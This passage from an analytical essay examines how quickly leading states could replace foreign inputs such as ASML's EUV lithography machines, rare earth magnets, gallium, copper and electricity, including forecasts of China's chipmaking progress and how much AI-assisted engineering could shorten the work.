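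Producing that light is difficult. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a post by Dylan based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, describes how a laser hits tiny droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, striking each droplet twice and heating it to 220,000°C. The hot tin gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to guide it through a vacuum using mirrors coated with very thin layers.

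Even the best of these mirrors reflect about 70 percent of the light, so just under 3 percent (0.7^10) remains after ten reflections. If a new maker's mirrors reflected 65 percent, only 1.3 percent would remain, and the machine would need about twice as much light to work at the same speed. The mirrors also need an almost perfect shape, because an error of much less than a nanometre can blur the pattern, and more light can't correct that.

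### Why the machine is harder to replace than the plant

Several companies know how to run an advanced fab, and a customer with enough money can buy the tools for one, but only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The American chipmaker Intel and others set up a research group for EUV in 1997, and ASML joined two years later. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006 and a full prototype in 2010. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) says chipmakers first used ASML's EUV machines for commercial production in 2019. Developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars by Dylan's account, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the work going.

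ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers, some of them almost as hard to replace as ASML itself. The German firm Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors, and another German firm, Trumpf, builds the laser. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. Low and colleagues report that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, while Dylan gives over 450,000 for the light source alone, so they must be counting different things. ASML's contracts forbid core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else, so a state that wants its own machine can't order the difficult parts and learn to assemble them.

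Service staff hold part of the knowledge. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the nozzle that shoots out the tin, which engineers can learn only by experience. ASML's engineers work beside the machines in its customers' fabs, and a TSMC manager described the two companies as "one team". After ASML first made EUV light, it spent most of the years between 2010 and 2019 making the machine bright and reliable enough to earn money for a chipmaker. Anyone trying to copy the machine therefore needs a capable chipmaker willing to use bad machines for years.

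### China's progress under export controls

China is the closest real case of a large state trying to replace inputs that other states deny it. It has never been able to import an EUV machine because the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the first sale in 2019. Between 2022 and 2024, the two governments also restricted the better immersion machines. China bought heavily while it could, importing about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, according to Low and colleagues. In 2024 it spent a record $49.5 billion on fab equipment of all kinds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). These purchases let Chinese plants keep growing while domestic suppliers caught up.

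Chinese toolmakers have advanced quickly where the work is easier. Domestic equipment made up about 10 percent of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2022 and 35 percent in 2025, above the official target of 30 percent. Tom's Hardware gives the shares by type of tool:

| Type of equipment | Chinese makers' share of Chinese fab purchases in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | over 40 percent |
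| Measurement | 25 percent |
| Lithography | 18 percent |
| All equipment | 35 percent |

If the overall share kept rising by about 8 points a year, it would reach 100 percent around 2033, but that projection is unreliable because the last points are the hardest to gain. Most of the 18 percent in lithography comes from machines for packaging and older chips. The shares also count a Chinese machine as fully Chinese even when it contains foreign parts. Still, a rise of 25 points in three years, mostly without advanced AI, is faster than the slow view implies. Export controls probably helped by giving Chinese toolmakers customers who would otherwise have bought foreign machines. Since the end of 2025, the government has also required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

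China has begun to make immersion DUV machines in small numbers. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, plans to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML delivers about 130 a year. The Chinese design is comparable to an ASML model from 2008. The first machines are going to chipmakers for testing, and nobody has published their speed or accuracy. China now makes a much larger share of the parts itself, but many critical components still come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited output to about five this year.

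Even 20 machines could matter if they worked. Suppose each exposes 100 wafers an hour, compared with 330 for ASML's best immersion model, and runs half the time. Suppose also that a 7-nanometre wafer needs 40 exposures on such machines. Each machine could then handle about 11,000 wafers a year, and 20 could handle about 220,000, nearly as many as TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona plant. The number of machines therefore matters less than whether they are accurate enough for chipmakers to use on critical layers.

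The EUV programme is much further behind. A team that includes former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, according to Asia Times, and contains parts from older ASML machines. It makes EUV light, but by August 2026 it had not yet exposed a wafer. The optics are a major gap. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Richard Yu, a senior manager at Huawei, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

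In the same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with 90 percent Chinese parts by its own count. It runs at 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts with a different method, and ASML's production sources deliver about 600, according to Tom's Hardware. Exposure time depends largely on brightness, so a machine with a 15-watt source would print roughly a fortieth as many wafers as ASML's. ASML's early prototypes were about that weak, and the company didn't reach 250 watts until 2017.

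Some of these announcements may be aimed at Washington or at state funders. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said China may want to persuade Washington that US restrictions are useless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Another Korean scientist pointed out that state-funded projects have to show results to get more money. In March 2026 the heads of several large Chinese chip firms openly described their country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

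### Forecasts for a Chinese EUV machine

Low and colleagues forecast China's progress by taking the time ASML needed to get from one milestone to a later one and adding it to the date China reached the first. For example, they treat China's 2025 prototype as similar to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC used ASML's machines for commercial 5-nanometre production in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that gap to 2025 puts China at the same stage between 2037 and 2039. They repeat the calculation from the start of each country's whole industry.

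| Starting point | Immersion DUV in large-scale 7-nanometre production | EUV in large-scale 5-nanometre production |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Most similar ASML machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

These dates are for large-scale commercial use, a much better measure than a first working chip. ASML had arguably pre-commercial machines for 13 years. A Chinese prototype that prints a few chips in 2030 would therefore be consistent with the forecast, though journalists would probably report it as a refutation.

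However, the method relies on a single company, and ASML had reasons to be slow that China doesn't have. ASML had to find out whether EUV would work at all, and it tried xenon as a fuel before settling on tin. Its suppliers needed a commercial reason to invest, while China's third national chip fund has $47.5 billion, part of which is now going towards lithography. China has also hired former ASML employees who worked on the original, and sources in the Shenzhen project say the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without them.

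Other differences could make China slower. ASML started with world-leading suppliers such as Zeiss and with chipmakers at the frontier. China's suppliers often grew out of university laboratories, and its chipmakers are less able to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer. Chinese chipmakers have also avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy from ASML. Chinese firms make less than 1 percent of the photoresist for the more advanced DUV machines and have barely begun research on photoresist for EUV, so China could complete an EUV machine and still be unable to use it without Japanese chemicals.

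For EUV, the mid to late 2030s seems a fair central estimate for commercial use without much help from AI. The forecast for immersion DUV now looks a little too slow. If Aishengna delivers close to 20 machines in 2027 and chipmakers use them for advanced layers, large-scale 7-nanometre production could come around 2030.

### Using older generations of chips

People who expect fast replacement can reply that China doesn't need EUV. Multipatterning lets a chipmaker print a fine pattern with a DUV machine by splitting it into several coarser ones and exposing each in turn. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC already does this on ASML machines at 7 nanometres and is trying to go smaller. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* describes the results as impressive but the method as far more expensive and inefficient than EUV.

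The extra exposures are one reason for the expense. Suppose a chip has 20 critical layers and each exposure succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. With one exposure per layer, 90 percent of chips come through (0.995^20). With four, 67 percent do (0.995^80), and the plant needs four times as much machine time for those layers.

Older chips also use more electricity. Each recent TSMC generation has needed roughly 25 to 30 percent less power than the one before at the same speed. Three generations have followed 7 nanometres (5, 3 and 2), so a 7-nanometre chip uses about 2.4 to 2.9 times as much electricity as a 2-nanometre chip for the same work. A state with plentiful power could accept that. Chips made at 7 nanometres are more than good enough for cars, machine tools, most weapons and robot control.

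This is probably the best defence of the fast view. It means foreign governments can make Chinese AI computing scarcer and more expensive by withholding EUV machines, but can't shut down Chinese industry that way. However, China still depends on foreign machines, because it makes all its advanced chips with the ASML DUV machines it already has. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban the servicing of those machines as well as new sales to the main Chinese chipmakers. It had not become law by August 2026, and Chinese fabs were already preparing for it by using independent engineers and grey-market parts.

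### Rival ways of printing chips

A new approach might avoid ASML's patents and suppliers. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing want to make EUV light with a particle accelerator. The ring would be 100 to 150 metres around, but it might produce enough light for several machines. The American company xLight is developing another kind of accelerator to feed light to ASML's machines, and the start-up Substrate is working on X-ray lithography. Canon of Japan sells machines that stamp the pattern onto the wafer instead of using light.

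An accelerator could provide enough light to make up for mediocre mirror coatings that absorb too much of it, but the machine would still need accurately shaped mirrors, a stage that positions each wafer to within a few nanometres, and suitable photoresist. Stamping needs neither this light source nor the mirrors, but Dylan reports that stamps with such fine details wear out, a problem that Canon has not solved despite years of investment.

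All these methods are also younger than ASML's. Low and colleagues advise heavy scepticism but don't rule them out, which seems reasonable for the next ten years at the present pace of research. AI would do more to raise the odds that one of them unexpectedly succeeds than to speed up a faithful copy of ASML's machine, because it could explore many designs cheaply. A government with plenty of AI researchers would do well to fund several of these methods alongside a copy, even if each had only a small chance of working.

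### What many more engineers could do

The fast view relies most on the number of AI engineers. More than 3,000 researchers work on China's EUV programme, according to Tom's Hardware, and a leading state might soon be able to assign the AI equivalent of millions. Low and colleagues expect AI to help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, with simulations, and with getting more information from each experiment. They consider the size of this effect one of the largest uncertainties in their forecast.

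ASML took about 12 years to get from its last demonstration machines to commercial 5-nanometre production. If AI made design and parts development five times faster, the time still needed would depend on how much of those 12 years went into testing on real wafers, and on whether AI also sped up the tests.

| How the 12 years divide | AI also makes testing twice as fast | Testing takes as long as before |
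|---|---|---|
| 8 years of design and parts, 4 of testing | 3.6 years | 5.6 years |
| 4 years of design and parts, 8 of testing | 4.8 years | 8.8 years |

So AI that could do nearly all of the engineering might cut the task from 12 years to between four and nine. If China had such AI in 2028 and had made little progress by then, it could have commercial EUV machines between about 2032 and 2037. Finishing in four years would require many fabs and laboratories to test parts at the same time, and suppliers who can make a new mirror as soon as AI has designed it.

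Kokotajlo suggested that superhuman AI could match ASML in under six months, which looks much too fast by this measure. In six months, a wafer could go through an advanced fab only about twice, so even if the first machine were perfect, its makers would hardly have time to prove it. The shortcuts he had in mind, such as buying ASML, could save a state years if ASML were free to accept its offers, but China mostly can't use them.

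After building its first good EUV machine, a Chinese maker would still need to scale up production. ASML produces about 70 EUV machines a year. If the Chinese maker started with five a year and doubled output every year, it would need almost four years to reach that rate. Robots would help most at this stage, once the design was settled.

### American dependence on ASML

The United States also depends on ASML, but the Dutch government would find it very hard to use that dependence as leverage. ASML makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, their light source comes from San Diego, and the company's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The US government could cut off the supply of American parts and software as easily as the Dutch government could cut off the supply of machines.

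Dylan asked former officials about the 2022 to 2024 negotiations in which Washington pressed the Dutch to restrict sales to China. None of the Americans mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason to hold back. They said they had moved slowly mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. The interviews concern one dispute, and officials may be reluctant to admit that an ally had power over them. But the Netherlands did restrict the sales, which fits their account. A monopoly on an essential machine gives its owner less leverage over a buyer that makes essential parts of that machine.

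If the United States lost ASML, it would start from a much better position than China. It would have the light source, many of ASML's engineers, and chipmakers with working EUV machines to study. It would mainly lack Zeiss's mirrors.

### The cost of full self-sufficiency

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that giving every major region its own complete chip supply chain would require at least $1 trillion in initial investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. The $1 trillion covers all the regions together, at 2019 levels of demand, though people sometimes quote it as the cost for one country.

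That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Its closest successor is the two organizations' 2024 forecast that companies worldwide would invest about $2.3 trillion in chip fabrication between 2024 and 2032, even without attempting self-sufficiency. TSMC alone could spend up to $64 billion in 2026, according to James, and its planned investment in Arizona already exceeds a quarter of the $1 trillion estimated in 2021. A complete supply chain for a single country at today's demand could therefore cost as much as the 2021 estimate for the whole world.

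A leading state could afford $1 trillion, which over ten years is $100 billion a year, or about a third of a percent of American output. China spends about $50 billion a year on fab equipment and still can't make an EUV machine. More money would let a state try several designs for each part at once and keep unprofitable toolmakers in business. That should shorten the wait by some years, but it would do less to speed up tests that must be run in sequence.

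## Minerals and energy: what geology and power supply allow

Magnets, robots and chips all contain metal, which takes ore and electricity to produce. A country can lack a metal because it has no ore worth mining, because it has ore but no open mine, or because it has a mine but no refinery. AI can't create ore deposits, but it can help geologists find them. Opening a mine depends largely on surveys, permits and finance. A refinery is a factory, so AI could help with it about as much as with the plants in the worked timeline.

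### Rare earths from mine to magnet

The United States mines plenty of rare earth ore but refines too little to meet its own demand. In *Rare Earths*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), Johnston (2026) puts American reserves (ore that companies could profitably mine now) at 1.9 million tons, enough to last 37 years at the 2025 rate of 51,000 tons a year. Only China mined more, at 270,000 tons. American industry used about 27,000 tons of refined compounds and metals, roughly half the tonnage the country mined, but imported two-thirds of them because domestic plants refined only 8,900 tons.

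These tonnages mix cheap and valuable metals. A kilogram of cerium oxide cost $1.71 in 2025, while the oxide of neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, cost $69. Import reliance rose from 53 to 67 percent that year, but most of the increase in imports must have been in cheap products, because the tonnage of imported compounds and metals rose by 169 percent while their total value fell slightly.

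China's control over mineral supply increases at each step after mining. The International Energy Agency (IEA) compares China's share of each step with what sites elsewhere could produce by 2035.

| Step | China's share in 2024 | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing sites should meet | Possible output outside China in 2035, with announced projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining of magnet metals | 60 percent | about 50 percent | over 50,000 tons |
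| Refining | 91 percent | 25 percent | under 40,000 tons |
| Magnet making | 94 percent | well below 20 percent | about 18,000 tons |

Geology explains little of China's present position in rare earth magnets. In 2005 China made only about half of the world's sintered magnets, the strong kind that motors need. Even if every announced project succeeded, other countries would mine almost three times as much rare earth material as they could turn into magnets, and would have to send the rest to China or leave it unused.

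When China began requiring export licences in April 2025, shipments of the affected metals and magnets fell sharply for two months. They recovered as officials granted licences, but magnets made outside China remained more expensive. In November 2025 Washington announced that general licences would in effect end these controls, but by December China had begun issuing them only to selected exporters, according to USGS's *Yttrium* (2026).

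Under the wider controls of October 2025, now on pause, even a magnet or device made outside China could need a Chinese licence if as little as 0.1 percent of it was Chinese dysprosium or terbium, according to Rhodium Group. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including over $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. The actual loss would probably be far smaller, because the estimate counts the whole value of a car that contains a few magnets. The pause also covers controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), so a breakdown in the trade talks would affect several industries at once.

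### American and Japanese efforts to catch up

American refining is growing quickly from a low base. Output of compounds and metals rose from 120 tons in 2021 to 800 in 2023 and 8,900 in 2025. Lazenby (2026) reports in *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* that the company made an unexpected adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026. But Hsiao (2026) points out in *Controlled scarcity* that Washington is paying for much of the supply chain inside this single company, so one bad accident could stop most of it.

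American production of heavy rare earths is much further behind. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong when a motor gets hot. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, finds that no American company produced any heavy rare earth in sustained commercial quantities in 2025, though at least five were building the capacity. Money is clearly not the obstacle. The country imported about 100 tons, which would have cost only about $100 million even if all of it had been terbium oxide, the most expensive at about $1,000 a kilogram.

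Dysprosium, which makes up 2 to 4 percent of a heat-resistant magnet, comes mostly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Rare earths always occur together in proportions that a miner can't choose, and Binder estimates that a miner has to process 50 to 100 tons of them to get one ton of dysprosium. At 3 percent dysprosium, 10,000 tons of these magnets would need 300 tons of it, three times what the United States imports of all heavy rare earths. Producing that much would require processing 15,000 to 30,000 tons of mixed rare earths, mostly cerium and lanthanum, which are in low demand.

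The US government has therefore funded several sources of supply. In 2025 it lent $150 million for a plant at Mountain Pass to separate heavy rare earths, $80 million to a recycler in Indiana, and $465 million to a company that mines suitable clays in Brazil. An Australian producer also plans a new separation plant in Malaysia.

Japan has spent the longest trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. After China restricted exports in 2010, the Japanese government worked with manufacturers to use less, and total demand fell to 30 percent below its 2010 level, according to the IEA. Japan also helped to finance the Australian mining company Lynas. After fifteen years of effort, Japan is less vulnerable but still depends on China. In January 2026, China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses, which the IEA took as a sign that the risk remains. AI might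 speed up efforts to use less, the part of Japan's strategy that worked best, because designing a motor or magnet that needs less dysprosium is mostly computation followed by tests on small samples.

Getting equipment could delay new refineries and magnet plants more than solving scientific problems. Among the equipment needed, the IEA lists separation cells, furnaces that cast thin strips of alloy, electrolysis cells and magnet presses. Few firms outside China make these machines, and buyers may have to wait several years for them. China has also banned exports of its processing technology since 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*.

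AI is unusually well suited to supplying some of the missing knowledge. To design a separation plant, engineers need data on how each metal divides between an acid and a solvent under many conditions. A robot laboratory could measure this in thousands of small vials, and the results would be easy to check. Replacing workers with robots would help much less. American rare earth mines and mills employed about 670 people in 2025, so a labour shortage is hardly what limits their output.

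The IEA estimates that meeting all demand outside China would cost about $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refining. The total is less than a quarter of what TSMC plans to spend in Arizona. If AI fills the gaps in data and allies supply ore and equipment, the United States could plausibly cover most of its needs for ordinary magnets by about 2030, and for heat-resistant ones a few years later.

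### Gallium and other by-products

Some metals are produced only as by-products of processing other ores. Gallium, used in radar, lasers and fast chips, is present in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at an average of about 50 parts per million, too little to justify mining bauxite for gallium alone. Refineries that turn bauxite into alumina (aluminium oxide) can extract the gallium from their process liquid if they install extra equipment, but few outside China have done so.

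Schnebele (2026) estimates in *Gallium* that China produced 99 percent of the world's 900 tons of raw gallium in 2025. The United States has produced none since 1987. It used only 19 tons, worth about $11 million at the average import price. American bauxite contains too much silica to be of much use, though some American zinc ores hold as much gallium as bauxite does.

The world has plenty of gallium. If the roughly 450 million tons of bauxite mined each year contain 50 parts per million of gallium, they hold about 22,500 tons, of which producers recover 4 percent. Existing refineries could therefore multiply output without new mines. But gallium is a by-product of alumina refining, so once every refinery extracts what it can, producing more gallium requires producing more alumina. A country also loses gallium production if cheap imports force its alumina refineries to close.

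China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and lifted the ban for a year in November 2025. Its commerce ministry has since extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, while keeping a ban on sales for military use, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Although the ban covered most of 2025, American imports of gallium metal more than doubled that year, to 25 tons, and the average price rose by about 30 percent. Gallium is hard to embargo because buyers need only tons of it and can ship it in small loads. Canada, Japan and Germany had been major suppliers in earlier years, and some of what they sell may have started in China.

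New gallium plants are on the way, but a little late. In October 2025, the aluminium company Alcoa and its Japanese partners were aiming for first output in 2026 from a refinery in Western Australia (Metalnomist, *Alcoa Australia gallium production moves from study to strategy*, 2025). Alcoa made its final decision to invest in July 2026, with backing from the Australian, Japanese and US governments (Mining Weekly, *Alcoa greenlights Australia gallium plant with US, Japan and domestic backing*, 2026), and did not break ground until August (Arnoldi, *Alcoa breaks ground at new gallium plant in Australia*, 2026). The plant should produce up to 100 tons of gallium a year, five times what the United States uses.

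A refinery in Louisiana could add up to 50 tons of gallium a year under a $450 million partnership with the Pentagon, though the USGS found no published timeline. The gallium would be produced in the United States, but almost certainly from foreign bauxite. The country would then depend on bauxite exporters instead of China, which would be an improvement because many countries sell bauxite.

Germanium, a by-product of zinc, may be harder to replace. It is used in the cores of optical fibres, which AI data centres need in large quantities. Rhodium Group puts China's share of production at 79 percent and thinks the few producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium could expand if data-centre companies promised to buy from them. Prices in Europe are already nearly three times those in China, according to Crux Investor.

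### From discovery to a working mine

A new mine takes far longer than a new refinery. S&P Global (2026) studied 232 mines that opened between 1990 and 2025 and found an average of 16 years from discovery to first output. Crux Investor gives the company's breakdown of a 16.3-year average:

| Phase | Average length | What fills the time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 12.3 years | drilling, environmental surveys, engineering, many of the permits |
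| From the final study to the start of construction | 1.7 years | finance, remaining permits |
| Construction | 2.3 years | access roads, pit or shafts, processing plant |

Robots that halved construction time would save a little over a year out of sixteen. There is much more time to save in the 12.3-year first phase, where AI could choose better places to drill, turn drilling results into a mine plan within days, and draft the environmental studies. It couldn't speed up a survey that has to follow a river through all four seasons. Much of the first phase is also waiting, because owners leave deposits undeveloped for years when prices are low. A government that needs the metal can eliminate this delay without AI.

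Mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 took an average of 17.8 years to go from discovery to opening, nearly three times as long as those that opened in the 1990s, according to *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025). Slower exploration, permitting and financing explain part of the increase, but the comparison may exaggerate it. S&P Global describes its sample as mines both discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025. If Manalo chose mines in the same way, one that opened in 1999 could have taken nine years at most, and slower projects discovered in the 1990s would count only in later averages.

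S&P Global (2024) put the often-quoted average for the United States at almost 29 years, the second longest in the world, after Zambia's. That average includes projects that have not opened yet, so it is better evidence that American projects get stuck than of how long a project takes when its government supports it.

For a programme of a few years, the relevant lead time runs from a known deposit to first output. A company that has finished its studies needs about four years on average to reach that point (1.7 for finance and permits and 2.3 for construction). The United States has many known deposits. Its copper reserves and resources exceed 275 million tons, about as much as Canada's and Australia's combined, according to *US has second-longest mine development timeline in the world, S&P Global says*. Rhodium Group cites an average of about eight years for rare earth mines outside China,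 though it may not count from the same starting point as S&P Global.

A state that needs deposits nobody has found yet is in a worse position. Companies' spending on exploration for metals other than iron fell for the third year in a row in 2025, to $12.4 billion, and the share spent on searching new areas was the lowest on record (S&P Global, 2026). If AI made exploration twice as productive, the gain would first have to offset these declines.

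### Falling ore grades

Fast growth would use up the best ore first. Binder estimates the cost by assuming that the capital needed to mine a ton of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, the share of metal in the rock. If the grade halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock per ton of metal. Smelting costs hardly change, because the mill first brings all ore to the same concentration.

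Copper is the most important case. Miners have extracted about 800 million tons in all of history, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the world's buildings and machines would therefore take about another 800 million tons. Today's mines work ore with about 0.5 percent copper, so mining ore with *q* percent copper would multiply the capital needed per ton of copper by 0.5/*q*.

| Size of the economy | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per ton of copper |
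|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5 percent | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37 percent | about 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25 percent | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15 percent | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful. Ten times the present stock of copper would be about 8 billion tons, while estimates of all the copper in minable deposits reach only 5 or 6 billion. Below a grade of about 0.1 percent, copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder himself thinks the extrapolation probably fails at this point. Well before then, builders would switch many wires and motors to aluminium. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

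Binder finds that poorer ore lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first few doublings, because mining is only about 4 percent of the supply chain for investment goods, and iron, the metal that growth needs most, is plentiful. The evidence for copper is good because geologists have measured the grades of many deposits. Binder expects nickel to need about 2.5 times as much capital per ton when the economy is five times its current size, but he bases this on a rougher judgement about lower-grade tropical ores.

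All of this describes the world as a whole, and a single country can run out much sooner. Suppose a fifth of the copper in use, or 160 million tons, is in the United States. The country's 275 million tons underground would let that stock grow to about 2.7 times its present size. After that it would have to import copper, recycle more or use aluminium, however much copper remained in Chile. For some other metals, the home supply is close to zero. However much capital it had, the United States could mine them only at costs far outside the range in Binder's table, because its rock contains almost no suitable ore.

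China produces the wider range of minerals. In 2023 it produced 74 of the 77 that the USGS tracks and was the top producer of 39, according to USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries*. But it doesn't produce enough of all of them, and it still buys much of its ore abroad. Foreign governments that wanted to use minerals against China would have to withhold ore, which would be difficult because many countries sell it and some depend heavily on Chinese buyers.

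A country's current mining output is also a poor guide to what it could mine. According to the USGS's 2026 survey, the United States dominated lithium production in the mid-1990s and was a close second to China in rare earths. It now imports more than half of its lithium, even though it still has the ore.

### How fast each leader adds power

China has recently added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, mostly solar and wind (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor). The United States has added around 50 gigawatts a year, including batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any. These figures overstate how much electricity both countries gain, because a solar farm produces on average only 15 to 25 percent of its maximum. The capacity the United States adds each year generates perhaps 100 terawatt-hours annually (a terawatt-hour is a billion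 kilowatt-hours), while China's total output has grown by about 500 terawatt-hours a year.

China could also get more from plants it already has. Rhodium Group reports that China has added roughly 100 gigawatts of coal power a year, and that most of these plants run well under half the time. It estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the American figure, at no more than $80 per megawatt-hour. Because Chinese AI hardware needs about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computing, these data centres would do as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware. This hardware gap doesn't affect refineries, so China's advantage in power is larger for metals than for AI.

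American developers face long waits for gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. Manufacturers had so many orders that a large gas turbine ordered in 2025 would typically arrive around 2029 or 2030. Large transformers, which raise or lower the voltage between a plant and the grid, took two to four years to arrive. New power plants had typically started operating about five years after applying for a grid connection. In August 2026 Rhodium Group still named equipment backlogs, connection delays, siting and permits as the main limits on new American power supply through 2030.

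A developer who orders everything and applies for a connection on the same day waits about five years, because the three waits overlap. Much of that time is spent queueing. Binder's figure for building a transformer is three months, out of a three-year wait, so a government could speed up a magnet plant by moving it to the front of the queue, at the expense of someone else's data centre. AI could shorten the grid queue too, because operators spend much of the time simulating how each new plant would affect the network. Any new power lines that the simulations show are needed would still have to be built. Some factories avoid the grid queue by installing their own generators, but they then have to wait for turbines.

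Rhodium Group thinks new factories in Japan and South Korea could ease the shortage of generators and grid equipment. Grid equipment is therefore another input that allies can supply to the United States faster than its own industry can.

### The power a home aluminium industry would need

Aluminium shows what these numbers mean for a single import. Before the recent conflict in the Middle East, that region supplied just under 20 percent of American aluminium, according to IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), and the war disrupted those exports. Suppose the United States decided to smelt another 4 million tons a year at home, roughly what it imports as raw metal. A smelter uses about 15 megawatt-hours per ton, so the new plants would need

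4 million × 15 = 60 million megawatt-hours, or 60 terawatt-hours, a year

The smelters would need a constant 6.8 gigawatts. At recent growth rates, the United States adds that much generation in about seven months and China in about six weeks. It is only about 1.4 percent of current US generation, so a government willing to ration electricity could run the smelters immediately by taking power from other users.

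If the market allocated electricity, those users would get it. In Binder's model, an AI server draws 12 kilowatts and earns $140,000 a year, or about $1,300 per megawatt-hour. Aluminium earns $200 per megawatt-hour at an assumed price of $3,000 per ton. A data-centre company can therefore outbid a smelter for every new power plant, and an AI boom would make it even harder for smelters to compete. So the state that gains most from AI may find it hardest to power its own metal industry unless the government reserves electricity for smelters.

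Even with enough power, American aluminium would still not be fully domestic, because smelters need alumina and the country lacks good bauxite to make it from. Clays contain practically unlimited aluminium, but extracting it costs more, and no country does so on a large scale today. Importing bauxite from several friendly sellers would be far cheaper than using clay.

### How fast power could grow with better technology

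A power system's energy output limits how fast it can expand. The limit depends on the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all its output went into making new panels, the number of panels could grow by at most 10% a day. In general, with a payback time *T*, the growth rate *g* can't exceed 1/*T*.

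Binder calculates from American input-output tables that today's solar farms take 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used to build them. If solar alone powered the construction of new farms, its output could double no faster than every 1.1 years, even if nothing else limited construction. Fossil fuels recover the energy used to produce them much sooner, which gives a leading state a reason to burn gas or coal first. Oil would run short, however, because Binder estimates that building five times today's capital stock would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, and only about 1,500 billion remain.

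In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers how short the payback time for solar panels could get after decades of engineering. Today's panels have a long payback time partly because they have to survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, they would only need to last one year. Binder's design is a plastic film, less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, that robots would roll out on the ground and pin down with steel staples. Its light-absorbing layers are perovskites, a family of crystals that work even when extremely thin. Iron-air batteries would store power for the night, and aluminium lines would transmit it.

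With storage and a 1,000-kilometre line, this system would repay its energy in 10.4 days. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and the faster the economy grows, the less time each factory has had to earn that energy back. Binder adds a term for this:

*g* × (*T* + *gK*) = 1

Here *K* is a sum over all the steps of production. Each step adds the energy it uses directly, measured in days of the system's output, multiplied by the number of days its equipment must run to process as much energy as went into building it. Aluminium smelting adds the most, 3 days × 16 days, or almost a third of the total of 154. With *T* at 10.4, *g* is about 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. The time needed to build the factories and process the materials raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across several versions of the design, Binder's limit stays between about ten days and a month, even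 with long transport delays.

These are upper limits. They assume a kind of double-layer perovskite cell that nobody mass-produces and a battery catalyst that lasts a year, though tests have covered only hundreds of hours. Binder designed the system with Claude's help and says the exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. The main finding is more robust, because even if the true payback time were ten times his estimate, energy wouldn't stop an economy from doubling in less than a year. He suspects that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, would set a tighter limit.

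In Binder's transition model, energy output takes four to five years to double for the first time. That figure is a much better guide for a state facing an embargo in the next few years. Solar would also need foreign inputs. China makes most of the world's panels today, so a sudden American switch to solar would begin with Chinese imports or new factories. Binder's future solar design needs caesium for its perovskite layers. Building 18 terawatts of that design would take about 60,000 tons of caesium, around a third of known world reserves, and the United States mines none. He expects engineers could find a version without caesium.

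## Permits and emergency programmes: how far a determined government can shorten the work

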